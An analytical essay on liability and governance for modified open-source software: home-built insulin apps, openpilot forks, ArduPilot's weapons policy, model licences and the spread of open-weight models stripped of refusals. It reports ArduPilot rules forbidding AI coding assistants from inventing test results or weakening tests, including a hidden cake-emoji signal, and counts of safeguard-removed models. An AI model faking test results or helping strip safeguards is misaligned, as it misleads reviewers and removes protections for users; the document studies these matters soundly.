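### Building, helping and handing over a copy

A person who builds an insulin system for themselves is usually in a safer legal position than one who gives it to somebody else. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) summarises a legal opinion on this that the German Diabetes Association commissioned in 2018. Building such a system is not a crime, but the manufacturers of the pump and sensor are not liable if something goes wrong, because the builder uses the devices for a purpose they were not intended for. Anyone who builds a system and passes it to another patient risks prosecution under medical device law and is responsible for the system under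 product liability law.

The legal position on helping someone else to build a system is less clear. According to the opinion, a nurse who trains a patient to use the system may legally become its operator, and even a doctor who only introduces the patient to an experienced user could face prosecution for putting an unapproved device on the market. That would discourage doctors from sending beginners to the people who do most of the teaching. Oliver and colleagues list no corresponding rule for an ordinary user who talks a friend through each step.

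British doctors seem to have more freedom. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* (Roberts, Moore and Quigley, 2021) found that even specialists avoided mentioning home-built systems because they feared breaking the guidance of the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The paper argues that the guidance forbids neither discussing the systems nor prescribing for them. Dickson and colleagues add that a doctor could be negligent if they stop prescribing pump and sensor supplies because a patient mentions wanting to close the loop, and the patient then comes to harm.

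*Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021) presents common guidance for clinics from 44 health professionals and four legal experts in over 20 countries. The group found no legal precedents and too much variation between countries for a single rule. They advised professionals to support patients who choose these systems, within local law. They also treated help from a friend, an experienced user or a doctor as a normal way to reduce the work of building a system. Eight of the twelve authors had personal experience of using open-source systems, which may explain their sympathy for patients who choose them.

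The group suggested that a clinic's own disclaimer could record that the patient knows the system is unregulated, that the clinic can't take responsibility for it, that it may not meet local data protection rules, and that the patient has to keep researching it. Such a record could help show that the patient received the information, but it probably wouldn't protect a doctor who gave careless advice. British doctors must also tell patients about any material risk of a treatment, and a general statement that a system is unregulated may not be specific enough to meet this duty.

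Children can't accept a risk the way adults can. According to Braune and colleagues, at least a fifth of users were 19 or younger. Barnard and colleagues argued in a 2018 commentary that a system is no longer do-it-yourself when a parent, carer or partner sets it up for someone else, and that whoever set it up could become liable, according to Endocrine Today's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns*. In Britain, parents generally decide on a young child's treatment, but a court can step in if there is a dispute. The parents would probably have to show that the home-built system was in the child's best interests compared with an approved one. Dickson and colleagues say that no court has considered such a case.

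### The Vancouver clinic's waiver

The Vancouver clinic BCDiabetes installs the apps for its patients under a written waiver. Elliott, the clinic's owner and medical director, reports in *Looping with BCDiabetes* that it had installed and supported systems for 2,479 people by 24 July 2025. Of these, 2,022 used Loop, 362 AAPS, 73 iAPS and 22 Trio.

The under-18 version of the form gives parents much more information than any of the four disclaimers in the table. Elliott describes the apps as experimental, lists the approved alternatives, mentions dangerously low and high glucose, and gives the numbers of severe events the clinic has recorded. He also discloses that the clinic earns money from the installations, and tells parents that nobody has published a study of Loop Caregiver, an app some of them may also install to give a child insulin remotely.

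Other parts are less careful. Elliott writes that the clinic "cannot recommend" the systems because no regulator has approved them, but then reports that, in the clinic's experience, they perform at least as well as three commercial systems and cost less. Many parents would take that as a recommendation. He also assumes that iAPS is as safe as AAPS because it uses the same algorithm, although connection faults and display errors can differ between apps.

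Parents who sign confirm that they had already planned to build the app themselves but preferred a professional installation because of its complexity. This presumably helps the clinic argue that it only assisted. But the clinic supplies the iPhone apps through its own Apple developer account, and parents may not share them without its written consent. That looks more like handing over a finished copy, which the German opinion treated as an offence.

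Each iPhone copy of the app expires after 90 days, as does a Loop app built in a browser. The clinic's engineers renew the apps every 75 to 80 days, which leaves 10 to 15 days for Apple to approve the new version. If Apple refuses or takes too long, the app stops working, and the parent has to switch to another way of giving insulin or build the app from source code. The form warns parents that they may have to do this immediately.

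The parent also releases the clinic from all claims, including claims for injury and death. This may not bind the child. In *Wong v. Lok's Martial Arts Centre* (2009), a boy was injured while sparring after his mother had signed a similar release. The Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the province's law does not let a parent sign away a child's right to sue for negligence. The same law governs the clinic's form, so an injured child could probably still sue. The age of majority in British Columbia is 19, so the adult form may not bind an 18-year-old who signs it.

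A release signed by an adult may not be binding either. Canadian courts often uphold waivers for risky sports, but medical treatment is different because patients may have little choice. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. Someone who chooses an experimental app over an approved one has more freedom than someone who urgently needs a hospital, so a court could enforce the app user's release.

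### The new European rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is due to make software subject to no-fault liability. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the defendant can show otherwise.

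Where these rules apply, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm. On this wording, a parent's mistake would not normally reduce an injured child's claim, since the child is not responsible for the parent's actions.

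The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That should protect the volunteers behind AAPS, Loop and Trio. The Directive's introduction also states that source code on its own is information, not a product, which further protects projects that publish only code and leave users to compile it.

Under this Directive, someone who makes a product for their own use, such as an insulin app, still counts as a manufacturer. But manufacturers are not liable if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Both terms require a commercial activity, so a person who compiles an app for private use is not liable. A friend who gives away a copy without any business purpose is probably not liable under the Directive either, though the ban on supplying unapproved medical devices is a separate matter.

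Comma.ai gives openpilot away, but that does not by itself make the supply non-commercial. The company sells the hardware on which openpilot runs, and openpilot uploads driving data to the company by default. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as a commercial activity. If comma.ai supplies openpilot in Europe, the company would therefore be unwise to rely on the words "not a product". A European clinic that charged for installing insulin apps, as the Vancouver clinic does, would have a similar problem.

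The protection for volunteers doesn't extend to businesses that use their work. If a company sells a crop-spraying drone that runs ArduPilot, and a fault in the firmware makes the drone hit someone, the company is liable for the whole drone, including the firmware, even though volunteers wrote it for free.

### People who modify a product

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee to count as substantial. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) advises anyone who forks an open-source project, alters it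 and supplies it to customers to expect to be treated as a manufacturer. Januschewsky works in communications and is about to test his first app for other users.

Suppose a shop sells comma devices with its own fork of openpilot, in which it has changed how the car takes bends. If a car leaves its lane on a bend, the shop may be liable. But modifiers are not liable for a defect in a part that their modification did not affect, so the shop has a defence if the fault was in another part of the program, such as the code that responds to the brake pedal.

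A company that sells a fine-tuned model would find this defence much harder to use. If it trained the model on recipes and was then sued over dangerous medical advice, it would have to prove that the recipes did not affect the medical answers, even though the same weights produce both. Keeping the original model and testing both versions with the same questions could help, but a few matching answers would not prove much.

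The original developer's liability is also uncertain. Under the Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" a third party's modification. No court has yet decided whether an open licence, which gives everyone permission to modify the software, counts as consent. If it does, a company that released an open-weight model commercially might remain liable for some defects that others introduced by fine-tuning it. The company would argue that permission under copyright law is different from approving a particular change.

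The Directive would do little for many victims of a modified model. It covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It probably doesn't cover money that a person sends to a fraudster. A victim would also have to identify the model and find a business responsible for it, but many fine-tuned models come from hobbyists who publish them for free.

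### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive generally needs a national law before one private party can rely on it against another. Germany's parliament passed such a law on 8 October 2026 and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data.

By 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft. Consultation had closed on 12 November, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. If Austria misses the deadline, a person injured there in January 2027 may have to rely on the older law, under which it was disputed whether software counted as a product.

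The Directive does not cover every claim about AI. The European Commission also proposed rules to help people prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive separate AI liability rules.

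### What model licences forbid

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow people to use, change and sell a model for almost any purpose, as long as they keep certain notices. Neither licence forbids refusal removal. Meta's Llama licence and Google's Gemma 3 terms also allow modification, but both forbid certain uses, such as fraud. Anyone who distributes a modified version has to pass on the restrictions too.

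| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Recent Llama licences | Gemma 3 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | none listed | listed in a separate policy | listed in a separate policy |
| Getting around safety measures | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Restrictions on modified versions | keep notices | pass on the licence, with its policy | include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement |
| Claims by third parties | user does not have to indemnify the developer | user must indemnify Meta | no such general duty |

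Meta's indemnity is similar to comma.ai's and is likewise worth only as much as the user can pay. Google also reserved the right to restrict uses it believed broke its terms, but in practice it can't switch off a file on someone else's computer. In April 2026, Google dropped the special terms and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

### Whether the restrictions survive copying

People who build on a model often drop its licence restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face with those of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. When developers used a model in an application, they dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases by choosing a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that licences also tend to become more permissive when one model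 is built from another, often in breach of the earlier licence.

A wrong label hides the original terms, which still apply. Someone who downloads a model marked "MIT" has little reason to check whether it descends from a Llama model whose licence forbids what they plan to do. Some authors may not have checked either, so these figures don't show how many people broke the terms knowingly.

Developers have rarely tried to enforce the restrictions in court. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), found no developer that had sought damages or a court order against anyone for breaking such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice in 2023 over a script for downloading its leaked first LLaMA model, but the notice concerned unauthorised copying rather than how people used the model. In November 2024,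 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta replied that its policy forbade this, but it could do little about a model that anyone could download.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce the restrictions. Copyright protects human creative work, and a training program sets a model's weights automatically. If copyright does not cover the weights, the terms are only a contract, and a person who got the file from somebody else may never have agreed to it. ArduPilot's developers have a stronger copyright claim because people wrote their code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the author of open-source software for model railways could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of its licence.

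The restrictions can still influence businesses that want to avoid a dispute with Meta or Google. A company's lawyers may reject a model because its licence forbids the planned use, even if they doubt that anyone would sue. A fraudster already breaking the criminal law has much less reason to care about a licence.

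## Rules for sharing modified code

Openpilot's licence lets anyone change the code and pass it on, however dangerous the change. ArduPilot's does too, provided that anyone who distributes a modified version also shares its source code. The people who run these projects therefore can't do much to stop a bad fork. They can still refuse changes to their own version, forbid others to use the project's name, and decline to help. Comma.ai can also block people from its servers.

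### openpilot's rules for forks

Comma.ai lists its rules for forks on its *Safety* page. Two apply to every fork: developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring, or the checks for excessive steering, braking or acceleration.

The rule against weakening driver monitoring closes a loophole. Suppose openpilot warns a driver who has looked away for 6 seconds, and a fork raises this to 30. Monitoring is still on, but at 110 km/h the car travels another 730 metres before the warning. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* was slightly more flexible. openpilot used both a camera and a check for hands on the wheel, and a fork could drop one of them for as long as Tesla considered one enough. The rules on the *Safety* page don't include this exception.

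Comma.ai lets developers of forks change the code that runs on the panda, the separate processor that blocks dangerous commands. But a fork that changes any of this safety code can't use the openpilot trademark, even if the change is an improvement. Its developer must also keep the full set of safety tests, make sure they all pass, and write any new tests the change requires.

One such test might simulate the driver pressing the brake, send a command to accelerate, and confirm that the safety code blocks it. This would catch a developer who accidentally broke the brake rule while working on something else. The tests are less useful for a newly supported car if the same person writes both the code and the test. If that person has misunderstood which message the car sends when the driver brakes, both will contain the same mistake and the test will pass.

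The penalty for breaking the rules is a ban from comma.ai's servers. The ban applies to the fork's developer and all its users, including those who didn't know about the rules.

### sunnypilot and Apilot

The developers of sunnypilot, one of the larger forks, adopted comma.ai's policy for all their official versions. Under sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, people who break the policy also lose access to sunnypilot's own channels. In the developers' examples, speed control has to switch off when the driver presses the brake or turns off the main cruise switch, and it must not resume by itself when the driver releases the brake. These examples mention only acceleration and braking, whereas the brake rule in comma.ai's blog post also covers steering.

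For a long time, outsiders could not easily check whether sunnypilot followed the rules, because from version 0.8.12 onwards its developers published the panda's safety code only in compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. In July 2024, the developers announced in *A New Chapter* (2024) that all the source code would be public. By then the fork had over 2,500 monthly users, up from fewer than 20 at the end of 2021, all relying on safety code they couldn't inspect. The developers also admitted that too much of the knowledge was concentrated in a few people.

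By contrast, the developer of Apilot, a Korean fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, opens the project's page by telling users that comma.ai has put Apilot on its list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and "various convenience options". The developer warns that anyone who installs Apilot and uploads data will get their device banned, and that users are responsible for any ban or accident. The developer advises people with doubts to install the official version or a fork that comma.ai recommends. According to the Korean notes further down the page, the developer has also modified the panda's code.

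One of Apilot's convenience options turns cruise control back on when the driver releases the brake, which sunnypilot forbids. If a driver brakes for a cyclist the camera hasn't noticed, then briefly lifts the foot to see what the cyclist will do, stock openpilot leaves speed control off until the driver switches it on again, and the car keeps slowing. With the Apilot option, the car can start holding its current speed if it is going fast enough. The developer's sample settings for a Hyundai Santa Fe turn this option on and set the minimum speed to 40 km/h.

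Comma.ai's listing led to a prominent warning, which is more than most modified software has, but it didn't remove Apilot or make its developer take out the option. The warning has more information about losing a server account than about losing control of the car. It would be more useful if it explained how the changes could cause a crash.

### What a ban costs the user

A car can run openpilot without comma.ai's servers. According to the openpilot introduction that Apilot reproduces, owners can view their uploaded drives on an online service called comma connect. A banned owner loses that service, but the fork still steers the car. Owners can also turn off data collection, and a ban has no effect on an owner who never connects the device.

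Forks were also easy to install. On the comma three, an older device, the user typed in a web address and could get another person's version by replacing comma.ai's name in it with that person's GitHub username. A ban doesn't delete software already on the device.

The threat probably affects developers more than users. A developer who wants a popular fork has a reason to follow the rules if breaking them means every user loses comma connect. The threat is weaker for a developer whose users mainly want the forbidden features.

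Banning a device can also deprive Comma.ai of useful data. The company trains its models on uploaded drives, which also include records of crashes and of the messages sent on the car's network. If a car running a banned fork brakes for no reason, the company is less likely to receive the log it needs to find the cause. Bans may be justified as a way to discourage unsafe forks, but they leave the company knowing less about the cars most likely to have a problem than about other cars.

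### A fork that kept the code and lost the name

Comma.ai has also used its trademark directly against a fork. The developer of phoenixpilot, a fork for Ford vehicles, posted a letter from the company's lawyers in *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, a thread on a Linux forum. Ford's steering system reportedly stopped accepting openpilot's commands after ten seconds, except when the car was parking itself. The developer therefore sent it a false speed to make it behave as if the car were parking, even on a motorway.

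The lawyers called this dangerous and asked the developer to stop doing and promoting it. They also demanded that the developer stop using the names "comma" and "openpilot". The developer removed the names but kept the code. Most people in the thread took the developer's side, and several pointed out that the licence allowed the changes.

One participant was less sympathetic because the developer had switched off the panda's checks. The developer replied that the main program still disengaged when the driver braked, and that they would turn the panda's checks back on once the steering worked. But the checks are needed most before then, while the main program is most likely to have bugs.

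The thread gives mainly the developer's version of events, but it shows how little control a trademark gives over the code itself. The developer renamed the fork because of the letter, but the false speed remained.

### iAPS and Trio

The insulin projects have no service like comma connect that they can withhold. Their main protection against a bad change is the review of each pull request, or proposed change, before anyone merges it. But a maintainer who controls a project alone can merge their own work without anyone else reading it first.

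The dispute that split iAPS was partly about rules for sharing modified code. The app grew out of Ivan Valkou's FreeAPS X. The maintainer of a later version of FreeAPS X called it "highly experimental", welcomed pull requests and said more developers were needed for review. After iAPS reached version 3.0.0, some of its contributors left and started Trio. Trio's 2024 introduction attributes the separation to "differing views on development, open source, and peer review".

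The iAPS side does not seem to have published its own account of the disagreement. Its introduction says that pull requests are "highly encouraged" and gives one person's email address for questions and other contributions. Since both projects invite outsiders to submit code, the disagreement was presumably about who had to approve a change and how openly it was discussed, but that is a guess based mostly on Trio's description. A more recent introduction to Trio leaves out the quarrel and says that the app emerged from the community's earlier work. It also mentions backing from the Nightscout Foundation, a charity that supports open-source diabetes software.

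An open licence lets unhappy contributors leave with a copy of the whole program, as the Trio developers did. Employees who think their company reviews its code badly can complain or resign, but they usually can't take the code with them. The drawback of the Trio split is that there are now two apps to maintain. If someone finds a fault in code that both inherited, each project has to fix it, and users of one may not hear about a warning from the other.

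According to Loop and Learn, a volunteer named Theresa told a developers' meeting in Vancouver in late 2025 that she had feared the split would fracture the community, but had found generosity and a shared vision instead. Loop and Learn supports Trio users, so this account comes from one side of the split. The group now also has guides for people moving from iAPS to Trio, although the Vancouver clinic's figures from July 2025 still showed more than three times as many iAPS users as Trio users. Nobody seems to have compared faults or injuries in the two apps, so we can't tell whether Trio's approach to review has made it safer.

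### Why Loop removed support for Dana pumps

Loop and Trio share a lot of code for communicating with pumps. On 14 September 2025, Loop's maintainers released version 3.8.0, which added support for two Dana pumps through a driver called DanaKit. The driver sends commands to the pump and reports how much insulin the pump has delivered. The maintainers removed DanaKit from the main version on 31 October.

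According to LoopKit's *Releases*, people using the Dana driver with Loop 3.8.1 had reported several problems with how the app counted boluses and insulin on board. The maintainers concluded that a pump driver that works in Trio needs separate testing in Loop. Loop and Learn told users that the two apps handled boluses differently and that the developers had to resolve this before Dana support could return.

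An invented example shows how the same driver can be safe in one app and unsafe in another. Someone asks for 5 units and stops the pump after 1, leaving 4 undelivered. The driver works this out and reports 1 unit. The first app takes that as the final figure and records 1. The second app expects the driver to report the full amount requested, so it subtracts the undelivered insulin itself:

1 − 4 = −3 units.

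Soon afterwards the person's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. Before counting insulin on board, the dose is (180 − 100) ÷ 40 = 2 units. The first app subtracts 1 and gives 1 unit. The second subtracts −3, which adds 3, and gives 5 units.

Loop had already had a real bug of this kind, called "Negative interrupted bolus", in which the app could subtract the undelivered insulin more than once. Version 3.6.3 fixed it in July 2025.

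A limit on insulin on board would give less protection than it seems to, because it relies on the same count. Since version 3.2.0, Loop has restricted automatic dosing so that insulin on board stays below twice the user's maximum bolus, or 10 units for someone with a maximum bolus of 5. If the app's count were missing 4 units, the body would hold 14 units when the count reached 10.

A developer who tested only the driver in this example would find no fault, since it correctly reports 1 unit. The second app might also have worked with every other pump. The fault appears only when someone combines the two, much as the altered Gemma model went wrong with an outdated chat template.

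Some people were wearing a pump that needed the Dana code, so the maintainers couldn't just delete it. They kept version 3.8.1 on a separate branch for existing Dana users who understood its problems, and put newer work on an experimental branch for experts. Dana users had to choose one of these branches deliberately, because an app built from the ordinary version 3.8.2 could no longer control their pump.

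Restoring the driver has taken much longer than removing it. In January 2026, marionbarker opened a draft pull request, *Add support for DanaKit and MedtrumKit to Loop*, for Dana and for Medtrum, another make of pump. LoopKit warns in *Dana Pump* that if the Bluetooth connection drops during a bolus, the app may record the bolus as finished while the pump is still delivering it, and the user can't cancel it from the app. LoopKit describes this as a problem for open-source insulin apps on the iPhone, not just Loop, so the driver may not be entirely safe in Trio either.

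The developers are introducing another shared driver more gradually. The Nightscout Foundation says that OmnipodKit, which will eventually support Omnipod 5, is in the latest version of Trio but only in Loop's development branch. The foundation asks users to try the driver first with the older pods they already have. If something goes wrong, the developers can then rule out a new type of pod as the cause.

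### ArduPilot's rules for contributors

Anyone adding code to ArduPilot must satisfy its maintainers, whatever the licence allows people to do with their own copies. By February 2026, the project had also written rules for contributions made with AI coding assistants. These rules require contributors to disclose the use of AI, provide evidence of testing, and understand every line well enough to defend it in review. They prohibit assistants from inventing test results, weakening existing tests without a clear reason, or guessing how a failsafe should behave.

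If a contributor asks the assistant to hide its involvement, the rules tell the assistant to put a cake emoji in the summary to secretly alert the reviewer. This fails if the assistant ignores the instruction or the contributor has read it in the public file, so the tests and human review are more dependable.

The project's rules on weapons cover more than submitted code. Under the code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) published that January, members pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate weaponisation. Unacceptable behaviour includes modifying the code for weapons and designing, testing or using an armed vehicle that runs ArduPilot. Members must also not knowingly help with projects that would put the firmware in control of human lives, such as crewed aircraft. These rules apply even when a member isn't representing the project. The maintainers can reject code and ban contributors,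 but the code of conduct binds only people who take part in the project.

The developers also have a registered trademark. They encourage companies to use the ArduPilot name on products, but ask that the product be well tested, run an official or approved release, and not be intended to harm people or property. A drone company that wants customers to recognise the name has a reason to agree, but a military unit has little reason to put the name on its drones.

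### ArduPilot in Ukraine

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones running ArduPilot to attack bombers at airbases deep inside Russia. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the attack had destroyed a third of Russia's long-range strategic bombers. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives different estimates, a Ukrainian one of up to 40 aircraft and an American one of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed.

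Two of the project's founders were astonished. Chris Anderson, who wrote that he had launched ArduPilot from his basement 18 years earlier, called the news "crazy". Jason Short said he would never have predicted it and "just wanted to make flying robots". Neither founder defended or condemned the attack in these comments.

In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user worried about the military drones in the news, and one of ArduPilot's developers explained that the team had voted some years before to keep the project out of weapons. He acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in many conflicts, and said the team could do little except not support or advertise such uses. The line could also be hard to draw, because the team supports search and rescue.

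Other forum members disagreed about how much to worry. One had always felt uneasy that ArduPilot supported competitions to drop bags of flour, since hitting a target with flour involves the same calculation as hitting it with a bomb. This person was selective about whom to help. Another argued that people have a right to defend themselves and that the firmware had helped protect civilians.

In a second thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked whether anyone was testing the firmware against electronic warfare in Ukraine. Someone warned that the subject was divisive but answered in general terms that interference affects the electronics and good shielding helps. A member of the project later replied that the project would not discuss military matters. The original poster doubted that Russian forces would struggle with the moral dilemma.

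Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology, made a similar point to Hamill. She said Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had, because open-source licences do not restrict who uses the software or why. She thought lawmakers should decide which uses to forbid. That approach is reasonable for a company selling drones in Britain, but a law in one country does little to stop another country's army.

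The licence leaves ArduPilot's developers few ways to prevent military use. ArduPilot tells businesses that they can use the code without the team's authorisation or involvement, and armed forces can too. To forbid military use, the team would need the agreement of the many people who hold copyright in the code, and copies already released would keep the old terms. The duty to share source code applies only when someone passes the software on, so an army that modifies it for its own use can keep the changes secret.

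A company that makes the hardware has slightly more control, because circuit boards are harder to copy than programs. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bars sales of its drone components for weapons or military drones, or to customers in Russia and several other countries. A buyer could get around this by lying about the purpose or using a reseller, but that takes some effort.

### How the levers compare

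| Lever | Example | Whom it can influence | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | ArduPilot rejects code written for weapons | people who want a change in the official version | they keep the change in their own copy |
| Name | comma.ai withholds its trademark from forks that alter safety code | people who benefit from a trusted name | they rename the fork |
| Shared servers | comma.ai bans users of unsafe forks | owners who want comma connect | they keep the device offline |
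| Reputation | comma.ai lists Apilot as unsafe | users who check before installing | they want the feature and ignore the list |
| Refused support | ArduPilot won't discuss military use | people who need help | they have their own engineers |

Code review is the only one of these measures that can catch a fault before anyone runs the code. It depends on contributors wanting their work in the official version, and they may stop submitting it if review is too slow or arbitrary. A popular project with fair reviewers therefore has more influence over modified code than one whose contributors would rather work alone.

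All five levers depend on people wanting something from the project, whether that is approval, a name, a service or advice. Most insulin users do, because they need updates and somewhere to ask questions. An army that has downloaded a working copy of ArduPilot may never need to contact the developers again.

Cutting off support can also make things worse. If Loop's volunteers had refused to help anyone still using version 3.8.1 with a Dana pump, those users would still have had faulty dose counts, with nobody to warn them about new problems. Keeping a branch for them was safer because they didn't want to be hurt and were likely to act on a warning. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone building a weapon, because better advice would only help them injure people.

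## How modified open-weight models are shared and copied

People can usually fine-tune an open-weight model without involving its developer. No maintainer has to approve the change, and they don't rely on a server they could lose access to. Many people upload the result to a model hub, a website for storing and downloading models. Others may then compress it, republish it or build an app around it. Most modifications have nothing to do with which requests a model refuses, but models with modified refusal behavior spread in the same way.

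### What most people change

By 1 December 2026, Hugging Face had over 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). More than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A project like this can train a small model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes much less data. Fine-tuning also suits a clinic that wants to summarize its letters without sending patients' records to a company, or role-players who want a character to stay consistent through a long story.

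Programmers also often reuse existing models. *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) traced 435 cases of reuse between coding models, of which 205 (47%) were fine-tunes. One of these models only distinguishes computer code from ordinary text.

Laufer and colleagues mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. Fine-tuned models tend to be narrower than the models they are based on. For example, a large model often supports many languages, while its descendants list only one or a few, usually including English. When the team collected its data in 2025, the most downloaded model on the site detected sexually explicit images.

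### The share that removes refusals

Nobody seems to have published refusal removal's share of all modified models, but a rough estimate is possible. The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). By early March 2026, this AI security company had found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. A repository is a page on the hub together with its files. About 38% involved Chinese models, and 80% of those came from the Qwen family, which gives

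12,360 × 0.38 × 0.80 ≈ 3,760 repositories.

That same month, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, so people had deliberately removed the safeguards from about 3.3% of them. The share is 1.9% using Hugging Face's looser count of over 200,000, which includes every model tagged Qwen. For Google's models, it is about 1.5%, based on the 82,506 derivatives that Constellation Research quotes from a Hugging Face report in August.

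A fair guess is therefore two or three in a hundred, though counts of the total differ widely. That August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count of 151,448. The 12,360 repositories make up about 0.5% of all models on the site, including those not adapted from other models.

### From the original model to an app

One family of models in Laufer and colleagues' data consists of IBM's Granite 3.1 and its 146 descendants. Of the 18 direct descendants, 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but people kept modifying those until the family was five generations deep. Compressed copies usually have no descendants, because people download them to use and rarely train them further.

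Compression makes a model small enough for an ordinary computer. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to about 4 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Original developers leave most of the repackaging of their models to others. According to the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August report, the Qwen team made only 54 of the 28,531 versions of its models in one popular compressed format, and redistributors, who repackage and republish other people's models, made the rest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads of new models. Several of its authors work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to download records that outsiders can't see.

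App developers then choose a copy that is easy to install. Many get it from Ollama, a program that runs language models on a personal computer and has its own online library. People using the finished app may see only the app's name.

One commercial model that 10a Labs tracked went through all these steps. A company that sells access to AI models paid the creator of a well-known model series to make a version of a Mistral model without safeguards. Other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies. On GitHub, 77 projects used either the model or the company's paid service, and at least one imitated a chatbot made for criminals.

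### How 10a Labs counted

The 10a Labs researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms they considered strong signs of missing safeguards and 12 more that depended on context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. They also went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates into types and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 included 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of training data, but most were original modified models or compressed copies of them.

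| Step | Number found | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards from a model | 3,471 original models | at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which published only one |
| Compressing and republishing it | 8,164 copies | at least 1,011 accounts, three of which made 52% of the copies |
| Building an application | 1,643 projects on GitHub | mostly small projects |

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per original, based on 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals. A few popular models raise this average. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9. Many models probably have no copies.

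Only 24% of the producers also republished compressed models. The redistributors mostly take whatever is public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. The largest redistributor accepts requests from users and has had about 3,000 public discussions with them. The third largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 364 of those appear in the count, so it is closer to a general conversion service that doesn't check what it converts.

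Producers also tend to modify whichever models are popular. Chinese models' share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Qwen became widely used.

### What automation changed

Until November 2025, people published about 89 original models without safeguards each month. Then a developer released a program that automates the work. Over the next four and a half months, people published an average of about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

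The program accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so are well above the earlier 89 a month, so people using older methods were also publishing more. Some of them may have been reacting to new original models or to the publicity. Uploads made with a well-known program may also be easier to find by keyword search.

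The applications followed a different pattern, with growth starting before the automated program existed. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which was mentioned in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. This is plausible because developers can only use a model they can install. But the researchers did not compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which were also multiplying in 2025.

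### What the applications are for

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 that used, recommended or defaulted to a model without safeguards. General chatbots made up 37% of these. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs came next, with 16% each.

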